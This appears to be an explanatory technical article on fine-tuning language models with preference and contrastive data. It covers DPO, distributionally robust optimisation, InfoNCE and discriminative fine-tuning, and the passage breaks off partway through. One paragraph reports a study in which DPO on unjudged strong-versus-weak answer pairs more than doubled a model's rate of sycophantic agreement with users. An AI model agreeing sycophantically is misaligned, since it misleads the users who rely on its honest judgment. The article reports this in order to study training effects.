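# Distributionally robust objectives for fine-tuning language models on preference and contrastive data

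## What do fine-tuning, preference pairs and distributional robustness mean?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of documents. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller, chosen set of data until the model answers questions, follows instructions or does a particular job well. The simplest kind of fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers, and other kinds also lower the probability of bad ones. Developers can combine either kind with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which replaces the average loss over the training data with the loss on a less favourable mixture of data, so that the model still performs acceptably when its prompts or users differ from those the developers sampled.

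### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes $n$ prompts, each with a good answer, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

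$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,j-1}).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term. A token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds about 2.3. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the likelihood of the given answers, which is why this training is also called "maximum-likelihood fine-tuning".

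Pretraining uses the same loss formula. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses different data, smaller batches and a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower. SFT also masks the prompt, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. Lambert describes SFT as the first of three stages in current post-training, followed by preference fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

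The SFT loss depends on the probability of the right answer but not on how the remaining probability is divided among other answers, and this gap motivates much of the work on other losses. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the question of which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. In the paper's example, the right and wrong answers share every token except the last. Training on the right answer raises the probability of the final "9", and since the probabilities at that position sum to one, the total for the other tokens must fall. If "9" rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the wrong token "11" could stay at 0.40 while unrelated tokens lose the difference, and the model would still answer wrongly two times in five. With enough training on this one example, "11" would go to zero as well, so the concern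 is about the limited training that fine-tuning allows and about prompts outside the training set.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

One remedy is to include the bad answer in the data. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the SFT model generates two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. People often find choosing between two answers easier than writing an expert answer.

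Learning from choices requires some assumption about how they arise. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that the labeller picks the first answer. A reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, since adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well. It does put all labellers on one reward scale, and Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that real preferences vary too much with region, language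 and social trends for a single reward function to capture them.

The older way to use the model has two steps. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over the pairs. They then train the language model $\pi_\theta$ by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

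The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty for each unit of that distance.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of the reward model with some algebra. The best solution to the problem above has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

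$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can afford. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log c_\theta(x,y^+) - \log c_\theta(x,y^-)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

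where $c_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model from which DPO starts, so at the first step both ratios equal one and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the reference. For the formula to imply a 73% preference for $y^+$, the odds of $y^+$ over the other answer must rise by a factor of about 7 relative to the reference model when $\beta = 0.5$, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. These factors apply to whole answers, so over 200 tokens even the larger one comes to only about 5% per token.

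Each DPO update raises the log-probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, scaling both changes by a weight. The weight is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. So even plain DPO, which has no explicit worst case, gives some pairs more weight than others. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

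### Contrastive data

The DPO formula takes a better and a worse answer but doesn't require that anyone compared them, and developers increasingly use it on pairs that no one has compared. In preference data, a person or a judging model has compared two answers and marked one as better. Contrastive data gives each prompt a good answer and one or more negatives, which are answers whose probability training is meant to lower. An answer may be labeled a negative only because of where it came from.

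*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives a clear example of preference pairs built without a judge comparing the answers. To train its reasoning models, the Olmo team took 200,000 prompts and generated every preferred answer with Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong open model, and every rejected answer with Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The team filtered the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a wrong answer may still supply a useful contrast. It then trained on the pairs with DPO. The report calls them a preference dataset, but it also describes this stage as contrastive learning, which is the more accurate name.

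Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but the same answers became useful once the team paired them with worse ones. The recipe comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that the quality gap between the two answers can matter more than the quality of the better one. In its experiments on 8-billion-parameter models, performance dropped only slightly when no model above 3 billion parameters wrote or labeled the pairs.

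The source of the pairs also affects what the model learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose DPO data contained 125,000 unjudged pairs, each with one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, and 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training on the judged pairs alone produced a lower rate than training on the unjudged pairs alone. A plausible explanation is that the strong and weak models differ in manner as well as competence, and training on unjudged pairs teaches all of these differences.

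Discriminative fine-tuning, a method from Guo and colleagues, needs no second model. It samples the negatives from the model it is about to train, with added instructions that encourage poor answers. This takes little compute, but some of the negatives will be correct. Even a small or badly prompted model gets easy arithmetic right, and the data has no labels to identify those cases. These mislabelled negatives matter more when a training method focuses on the examples with the highest loss, as robust methods do.

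### Distributionally robust optimisation

Both losses so far are averages over the training data. A model can do well on average and still do badly on some part of the data. If that part makes up a larger share of the data in use than it did in training, the training average is misleading. Xu and colleagues give a simple example in which the training population mostly likes one style of completion and the users mostly like another.

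DRO builds the possible change into the objective. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The general problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q,\hat P) \le \rho\}.$$

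Here $z$ is one training example, such as a prompt with its answer or a preference pair, and $\ell$ is its loss. The empirical distribution $\hat P$ gives each of the $n$ training examples weight $1/n$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution $Q$ within a radius $\rho$ of $\hat P$ under some measure of distance $D$. The inner maximisation finds the distribution in that set on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimisation improves the model on that distribution.

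Researchers usually call the inner maximisation an adversary, though there may be no actual attacker. Useful values of the radius $\rho$ lie between two extremes. With $\rho = 0$, the adversary cannot change the data distribution, and the problem is ordinary average-loss training. A very large radius can bring the problem close to guarding against the single worst example, which Kuhn and colleagues consider too conservative for many practical uses.

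The choice of $D$ matters as much as the radius, because it determines which changes count as small. Work on language models mostly uses three measures.

For distributions over the training examples, the **KL divergence** of $Q$ from $\hat P$ is $\sum_z Q(z)\log\big(Q(z)/\hat P(z)\big)$. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to something outside the data, so the adversary can only reweight existing examples. The worst case has a closed form based on the log of an average of exponentials, which gives rise to the link with contrastive losses.

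**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move up to 20% of the probability from low-loss examples to high-loss ones. In principle it could also move probability to examples outside the data, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature forbids this, which makes the set another form of reweighting. The worst case puts all of the moved probability on the examples with the highest loss, so one mislabelled example could receive all of it, whereas a KL adversary spreads its weight more smoothly.

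Kuhn and colleagues explain the **Wasserstein distance** by comparing the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least total effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, given the effort of moving a grain from any place to any other. The adversary can therefore move the examples themselves, so the set includes distributions over examples that nobody collected. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that, unlike a KL set, a Wasserstein set around a finite dataset also contains continuous distributions.

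Reweighting cannot protect against a kind of prompt that is missing from the data, but moving examples might. It is hard, though, to define a small move when the example is a piece of text. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, perturb the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent it. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of such formulations, warns that the chosen measure of how far an example has moved may not reflect what people regard as similar. If it does not, the model gains protection against shifts that will never occur.

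### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the training prompts are everyday questions, on which a model has an average loss of 0.2, and 10% are legal questions, on which its average loss is 1.5. The ordinary training objective is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.33.$$

Now let the shares of the two kinds shift by up to 20 percentage points, which is a total-variation radius of 0.2. The adversary gains by making legal questions more common, so it goes to the limit, 70% and 30%:

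$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.59.$$

A KL radius of about 0.15 allows the same shift, as does a Wasserstein radius of 0.2 if the transport cost between the two kinds of prompt is always 1. With a flat cost like this, Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation. Jian and Yang use this fact for groups of users, which have no natural measure of distance between them.

The worst-case loss matters because it can change which model training chooses. Suppose a second model has losses of 0.3 on everyday questions and 0.9 on legal ones. Its average loss is 0.36, against 0.33 for the first model, so ordinary training would choose the first. Its worst-case loss is 0.48, against 0.59 for the first, so robust training would choose the second. The second model's average loss is 0.03 higher as long as the mixture stays the same, and whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the mixture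 is to change. During training, the robust objective gives each legal question three times as much weight in the update as ordinary training does, and each everyday question about a fifth less.

### What may the adversary reweight?

The figure of 0.59 was calculated with weights on kinds of prompt, so each prompt kept its relative share within its kind. If the adversary could reweight individual prompts with the same radius, it could put more weight on the hardest prompts of both kinds, and the worst case would be at least as high.

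Existing methods differ mainly in which part of the data distribution they allow to vary. Xu and colleagues allow the whole distribution of preference data to vary, without dividing it into groups. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, weight individual preference pairs to address wrongly ordered ones. Group robust preference optimisation weights groups of users and keeps the data within each group fixed. Jian and Yang argue that protecting a model against shifts at one level leaves it vulnerable to shifts at the others. They set separate radii for shifts in group shares, prompts within a group and preference labels, and keep the candidate answers fixed.

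The weights can also apply to units smaller than a prompt. Dong's survey formulates contrastive learning as DRO over the negatives, so that the negatives most easily confused with the right answer count most. In fine-tuning, those negatives are competing answers to a single prompt. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) goes to a finer level and defines its ambiguity sets over spans of tokens inside an answer.

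These adversaries can share the same min-max formula and even the same radius, yet protect against quite different failures. Extra weight on a hard negative helps the model avoid that wrong answer, while extra weight on an under-represented group of users helps it serve that group, and neither has the other's effect. One therefore has to decide what the adversary may reweight (rival tokens, rival answers, preference pairs, prompts or groups) before choosing the radius.

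## How does guarding against the worst case lead to a contrastive loss?

The min-max problem is awkward to train on directly because each model update can change which distribution is the worst. With a KL ambiguity set, however, the worst case has a closed form, and substituting it removes the adversary and leaves a loss that gradient descent can minimise. This is the contrastive loss that image researchers had already adopted for other reasons if the adversary reweights rival answers, and the SFT loss if it reweights rival tokens.

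### Charging the adversary for its changes

Let $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ be the losses of the $n$ items that the adversary may reweight, such as prompts, preference pairs or rival answers. The derivation is easiest if the adversary first faces a charge instead of a fixed radius. It may choose any weights $q_i$ that sum to one, but it pays $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence between its weights and equal weights:

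$$\max_{q}\;\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log (n q_i).$$

With a multiplier $\mu$ to enforce the sum, setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i - \tau \log(n q_i) - \tau - \mu = 0.$$

Only the first two terms differ between items, so $\log q_i$ must equal $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant. The worst-case weights are therefore

$$q_i^* = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

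This function is the softmax. The weights are automatically positive, and they maximize the objective because it is concave in $q$.

To find the value at the maximum, take the logarithm of $n q_i^*$ and multiply by $\tau$. The quantity $\ell_i - \tau\log(nq_i^*)$ turns out to be the same number for every item, so its weighted average is that number too:

$$L_\tau = \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)\Big).$$

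This is the log-sum-exp loss. Its gradient is $\sum_i q_i^* \nabla \ell_i$, so a gradient step on $L_\tau$ is a step on the worst-case mixture, without computing or storing the weights separately. The argument holds for any kind of item. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, applies the same result to the losses of whole groups.

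A large $\tau$ keeps the weights nearly equal, so $L_\tau$ is close to the average loss. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, $L_\tau$ approaches the largest loss. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) shows that the largest loss exceeds $L_\tau$ by at most $\tau\log n$.

### Replacing the charge with a radius

With a fixed radius $\rho$, the adversary may use any weights whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most $\rho$, and it pays nothing. The two problems are closely related. For permitted weights, $\rho - \text{KL}(q)$ is never negative, so adding $\tau(\rho - \text{KL}(q))$ to the expected loss cannot lower it. Maximising this larger quantity over all weights gives $\tau\rho + L_\tau$, which is therefore an upper bound on the worst case for every $\tau$. The smallest of these bounds is exact, because the problem is concave in $q$:

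$$\max_{\text{KL}(q)\le\rho}\;\sum_i q_i\ell_i \;=\; \min_{\tau\ge 0}\;\Big\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\tau)\Big)\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the dual of the left-hand side, and $\tau$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the radius constraint. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $\tau$ is $\rho - \text{KL}(q^*)$. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the adversary's distribution $q^*$ uses the full radius, with $\text{KL}(q^*) = \rho$.

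A developer who fixes the radius can minimise the loss over $\tau$ and the model's parameters together, which is much easier than solving a min-max problem. If $\tau$ is fixed instead, the current losses determine the radius. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, proves that each radius below a cap corresponds to exactly one temperature. If a single item has the highest loss, the cap is $\log n$. At that radius the adversary has put all its weight on that item, so a larger radius makes no difference.

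### Three rival answers

Suppose a prompt has one right answer and three rivals, and the loss for each rival is its score minus the right answer's score. Suppose these losses are 2, 0 and −2. If the scores are log-probabilities, the first rival is about 7.4 times as probable as the right answer, the second is equally probable, and the third is about 1/7.4 times as probable. The average loss is 0 and the largest is 2.

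| $\tau$ | Weight on gap 2 | Weight on gap 0 | Weight on gap −2 | Log-sum-exp loss | Expected gap under these weights | Implied radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

The log-sum-exp loss is lower than the expected gap because it subtracts the penalty. At $\tau = 1$ the penalty is 0.66, so the loss is 1.70 − 0.66 = 1.04. The radius cannot exceed $\log 3$, about 1.10, and the adversary nearly reaches that limit at $\tau = 0.25$.

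At that temperature, training on this prompt does almost nothing but lower the first rival's score, which is harmful if that rival is a correct answer that was mislabelled.

### InfoNCE as a robust loss

Contrastive learning began as a way to train networks on unlabelled data. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and training tries to give similar lists to two altered copies of one image (the anchor and its positive) and different lists to unrelated images (the negatives). The usual loss is InfoNCE. If $f(x,y)$ is the similarity of two encoded images, $y^+$ the positive and $Q_0$ the distribution that supplies the negatives, the loss for one anchor $x$ is

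$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log\frac{\exp(f(x,y^+)/\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q_0}\exp(f(x,y)/\tau)}.$$

Multiplying by $\tau$ and moving the numerator inside the average gives $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}\exp\big((f(x,y)-f(x,y^+))/\tau\big)$. This is the log-sum-exp loss, where each item's loss is the score of a negative minus the score of the positive.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove this connection in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They start from an objective that raises the positive's similarity and lowers the average similarity of the negatives. An adversary then chooses the distribution of negatives within a KL radius of $Q_0$, and the resulting problem is equivalent to minimising InfoNCE. The temperature, which practitioners had mostly tuned by trial and error, is the Lagrange multiplier of the radius constraint.

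The multiplier that fits a given radius depends on the scores, which change throughout training, but ordinary InfoNCE keeps $\tau$ fixed. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Not All Semantics are Created Equal* that a fixed temperature corresponds to the version with a penalty, and an optimised temperature to the version with a fixed radius. A model trained with ordinary InfoNCE therefore faces a worst case at every step, but the radius changes during training.

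Definitions of the loss also differ in whether the denominator includes the positive. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) includes it, while the theorem of Wu and colleagues leaves it out (though their sample code includes it). Without the positive, the adversary must put all its weight on negatives, so the model keeps pushing them away however low they already score. With the positive, the adversary can put weight on an item whose gap is zero, so the pressure on the negatives fades once the positive scores well above them.

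### Temperature, radius and variance

When $\tau$ is large compared with the spread of the losses, a second-order expansion of the exponential gives

$$L_\tau \approx \text{mean}(\ell) + \frac{\text{Var}(\ell)}{2\tau}.$$

Guarding against a small shift is therefore roughly the same as penalising variance. In InfoNCE the positive's score is the same for all of an anchor's negatives, so the variance is that of the negatives' similarities. Putting the approximation into the dual and minimising over $\tau$ gives the relation between temperature and radius:

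$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\ell)}{2\rho}}.$$

Wu and colleagues take this relation from *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019), which concludes that $\tau$ should change with the model during training. At a fixed $\tau$, doubling the spread of the scores roughly quadruples the radius. Kuhn and colleagues show that the relation is exact when the losses are normally distributed. The worst-case expected loss is then the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\text{Var}(\ell)}$.

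The gaps for a handful of rival answers are far from normally distributed, and the approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as $\tau$ falls. In the example with gaps of 2, 0 and −2, the variance is 2.67. At $\tau = 4$ the approximate loss is 0.333 and the exact loss is 0.327. At $\tau = 1$ the approximation gives 1.33 instead of 1.04. At $\tau = 0.25$ it gives 5.33, which is impossible because no weighted average of the gaps can exceed 2.

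The approximation works better on images than this might suggest. Wu and colleagues trained encoders on the mean-variance objective and on InfoNCE, using the best temperature for each dataset. The mean-variance objective reached 91.81% accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 92.19% for InfoNCE. On STL10, a similar set, it reached 87.24% compared with 87.91%. They also recorded the scores during training and found that lower temperatures did produce less variance among the negatives. The positives' similarity fell as well, which fits the idea that the variance penalty competes with the rest of the loss.

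### Does the worst case protect against false negatives?

Wu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why contrastive learning can work well despite false negatives. The negatives are usually random images from the same dataset, so some of them show the same kind of object as the anchor, and training pushes apart images that belong together. Several methods try to correct for this, but the plain method can do about as well when its temperature is tuned. On STL10, lowering its temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raised its accuracy from 81.05% to 87.91%. Two corrective methods, each at its best temperature, scored 88.20% and 87.46%.

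Their explanation is that the ambiguity set contains the ideal distribution of negatives, which has no false ones. If it does, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss that a developer with perfect labels would minimise. The radius need not be large. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of random negatives are false, and removing them shifts the distribution by only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11.

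The bound is correct but explains less than it seems to, because the adversary moves weight towards the negatives most similar to the anchor rather than selecting the ideal distribution. False negatives are likely to be among these, so a larger radius can bring the ideal distribution into the set while moving the weights actually used further from it.

The evidence on which way to adjust $\tau$ is mixed too. When Wu and colleagues increased the share of false negatives in CIFAR10, the best temperature fell. Qiu and colleagues argue that an image with many similar images in the dataset needs a higher temperature, so that training does not push them away from it. Both could be true, because Wu and colleagues tested a single temperature for the whole dataset, while Qiu and colleagues address differences between images. But the theorem alone does not show that a lower temperature makes a loss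 safe against mislabelled negatives.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The method can be over-conservative because exponential weights concentrate on the hardest negatives, although earlier work found that the most informative ones often lie in roughly the top fifth by similarity, not only in the top hundredth. It is also sensitive to outliers, since a single odd example with a high score can take a very large weight and make training unstable.

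Their correction, adjusted InfoNCE (ADNCE), multiplies each negative's exponential term by a bell-shaped factor, rescaled so that it averages one:

$$w(y) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{(f(x,y)-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The developer chooses the centre $\mu$ and the width $\sigma$, which are meant to move weight from the extreme negatives to an informative region around $\mu$. But the product of the two factors peaks at $\mu + \sigma^2/\tau$, not at $\mu$. With the CIFAR10 settings ($\mu = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.5$) and a temperature of 0.5, the peak is at 1.2, beyond the highest possible cosine similarity of 1. The hardest negatives therefore still get the most weight, but by a smaller margin than with InfoNCE. A negative with similarity 1.0 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with similarity 0.7, compared with 1.8 times under InfoNCE.

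ADNCE's gains are correspondingly small. On seven tests of sentence similarity with the language encoder BERT, the average correlation (out of 100) with human ratings was 76.25 for InfoNCE at its default temperature, 76.81 at a tuned temperature and 77.03 for ADNCE. With RoBERTa, a related encoder, the figures were 76.57, 76.81 and 77.10. ADNCE also adds settings that the developer must choose by hand. It cannot tell a false negative from a hard one, so it limits the damage from both in the same way.

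### The next-token loss has the same form

A language model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary at each position. Let $L_k$ be the logit of token $k$, $L_+$ the logit of the right token, and $K$ the size of the vocabulary. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *To Cool or not to Cool?*, let an adversary reweight the vocabulary, with $L_k - L_+$ as the loss of each token. For a fixed $\tau$ the result is

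$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\Big(\frac{L_k-L_+}{\tau}\Big)\Big).$$

At $\tau = 1$ this equals $-\log p_\theta(\text{right token}) - \log K$. The last term is constant, so the gradient is the same as that of the ordinary next-token loss. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore already a contrastive method, with the other tokens as its negatives. The worst-case weight on each token at $\tau = 1$ is the probability that the model gives it.

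The right token is one of the $K$ items, with a gap of zero. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the adversary puts a weight of 0.9 on an item that adds nothing to the loss, and only the remaining 0.1 falls on the wrong tokens. This is why SFT updates shrink as the model's probability for the right token rises.

The result qualifies the earlier example about 9.11 and 9.9, where "9" and "11" each started at 0.40. The SFT gradient lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to its probability, so "11", with 0.40 of the 0.60 on wrong tokens, receives two-thirds of the total decrease. If the model could adjust every logit independently, and the other tokens each had a probability of 0.001, one small step would cut the probability of "11" about six times as fast, in relative terms, as that of any other wrong token. In a real network, "11" can still hold steady because all the logits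 depend on the same parameters, and an update that raises the logit of "9" may also raise that of "11", counteracting the decrease.

This robustness covers only rival tokens, not changes in prompts or users, and each comparison is between tokens that could follow the right answer's opening words. Discriminative fine-tuning adds a comparison between the right answer and a complete wrong one, which SFT never makes.

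### A separate temperature for each example

If $\tau$ is a multiplier for a fixed radius, there is no reason for all examples to share one value. In their 2023 paper Qiu and colleagues give each anchor $i$ its own temperature and minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big\{\tau_i\log\mathbb{E}\exp(h_i/\tau_i) + \tau_i\rho\Big\}$$

over the model and all the $\tau_i$ together, where $h_i$ is the gap between a negative and the positive. Every anchor now has the same radius. An image of a kitten in a basket has many close relatives in a web dataset, and at a low temperature its weights would pile up on them and exceed the radius. Its temperature therefore rises. An image of the architectural details of a bridge has few relatives, so it gets a low temperature, 0.006 in their experiment. CLIP, a well-known model of images and captions, learned a single value of 0.01 on the same data.

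They trained image-caption models on about 2.9 million pairs. Replacing one tuned temperature with individual temperatures, in otherwise the same kind of training, raised accuracy on ImageNet, a test with a thousand classes, from 37.46% to 40.72%. Accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 61.09% to 58.91%. The paper also reports larger gains on imbalanced data, but these compare against an older method that differs in more than its temperatures. Compared with the single-temperature version, the gain was 0.7 percentage points on both CIFAR100, a balanced dataset with a hundred classes, and its imbalanced variant.

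The 2024 paper by Qiu and colleagues describes the drawbacks of individual temperatures. The number of parameters grows with the dataset. A temperature fitted to one example can overfit a bad caption or a misspelt word, and is no use for new data. The growth in parameters is less of a problem for language models, which compute all the logits at each step anyway, so a few steps of Newton's method can find the best $\tau$ for a position when it is needed.

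Their alternative is TempNet, a small network that predicts the temperature from the logits. For LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it works as follows:

1. It rescales the logits to unit length and compresses them to 256 numbers.
2. A second layer turns these into another 256 numbers, which serve as stand-ins for the logits.
3. A pooling step combines them with a formula that imitates the equation for the best $\tau$.
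4. An output layer squeezes the result into the range from 0.001 to 2.

TempNet has 8.2 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the 7-billion-parameter model. Developers can train it together with a language model or add it to a frozen one.

In the loss for choosing $\tau$, the right token's logit appears only in a term that doesn't depend on $\tau$, so the best temperature depends on how spread out the logits are, not on whether the model is right. An exact solution would give every position the same KL divergence from equal weights, and hence the same entropy, $\log K - \rho$. With $K = 32{,}000$ tokens and the paper's preferred radius of $\rho = 10$, that is about 0.37, roughly the entropy of an 88–12 split between two tokens. Exact temperatures would sharpen every prediction less certain than that and soften every prediction more certain.

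TempNet's actual predictions are more intuitive, with the highest temperatures for instructions such as "create" and "write" and the lowest for "calculate" and "convert". The exact formula would probably do the opposite, because it lowers the temperature when the next token is less certain, as one would expect in creative writing. So the network probably does more than approximate the exact solution with less computation, and its limited information about the logits may be part of what makes it useful.

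An ablation on GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, is consistent with this. Qiu and colleagues trained the model from scratch in four ways and measured its average accuracy on five tests of common-sense reasoning and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Training of GPT-2 | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, $\tau = 1$ | 31.44% | 49.86 |
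| Robust loss, exact temperatures | 31.78% | 49.13 |
| Ordinary loss, TempNet | 31.76% | 48.61 |
| Robust loss, TempNet | 32.24% | 47.32 |

The combination does best, but the accuracy differences are small compared with the stated uncertainty of about one percentage point on most individual tests, so the perplexity results are better evidence.

With LLaMA 2 frozen, adding TempNet raised average accuracy from 57.20% to 59.44% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.00% to 61.24% for the 13-billion one. Perplexity on Wikipedia text got worse, rising from 11.4 to 12.2 and from 10.0 to 11.1. The baseline used a constant temperature of 1, while TempNet's temperatures average about 0.8, so some of the gain may come from a lower temperature overall rather than from fitting it to each token. For a test of instruction following, Qiu and colleagues scaled TempNet's average temperature to the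 usual 0.7. In that test, TempNet raised the 70-billion-parameter chat model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model from 14.69% to 15.83%.

Two later methods also learn the temperature, but without guarding against a worst case. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) trains small additions to a frozen model to set the temperature for each token, using ordinary fine-tuning data. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) learns the temperature by reinforcement learning, using the same reward as for the answers. In both, the choice of temperature depends on whether the resulting text is right, unlike in the robust loss.

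## What does discriminative fine-tuning optimise, and how does it differ from maximum likelihood?

The next-token loss already compares the right token with the rest of the vocabulary, while discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) compares the right answer with other complete answers. Guo and colleagues borrow the idea from image classification, where the classifier scores every class and training raises the true class's score relative to the rest. This requires no preference data ranking "dog" above "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They write in their abstract that SFT "overlooks negative data".

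SFT also lowers the probability of wrong answers, so that criticism is only partly right. At the temperature Guo and colleagues chose for DFT, its exact objective is the same as SFT's. Any advantage of the DFT loss must therefore come from the few negatives sampled during training.

### A likelihood over whole answers

Let $s_\theta(y,x)$ be a score for how well answer $y$ fits prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all possible texts. Guo and colleagues define the discriminative likelihood of an answer as

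$$P_d(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_\theta(y,x)/\tau)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}\exp(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau)}.$$

DFT minimises the average of $-\tau\log P_d(y_i\mid x_i)$ over the training examples, which expands to

$$F(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_\theta(y_i,x_i) + \frac{\tau}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}\exp\Big(\frac{s_\theta(y',x_i)}{\tau}\Big).$$

The first sum raises the score of each given answer. The log-sum-exp term lowers the scores of all texts, mainly the highest. This term has the same form as the loss against a KL adversary that reweights all the texts the model could write. The given answer is one of those texts, so once it scores well above the others, the term has little effect on their scores.

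The remaining choice is the score. Contrastive methods for images compare embeddings, but a network trained only to produce embeddings cannot write an answer. Guo and colleagues use the model's own log-probability instead, so that raising an answer's score also makes the model more likely to write it. They consider two versions:

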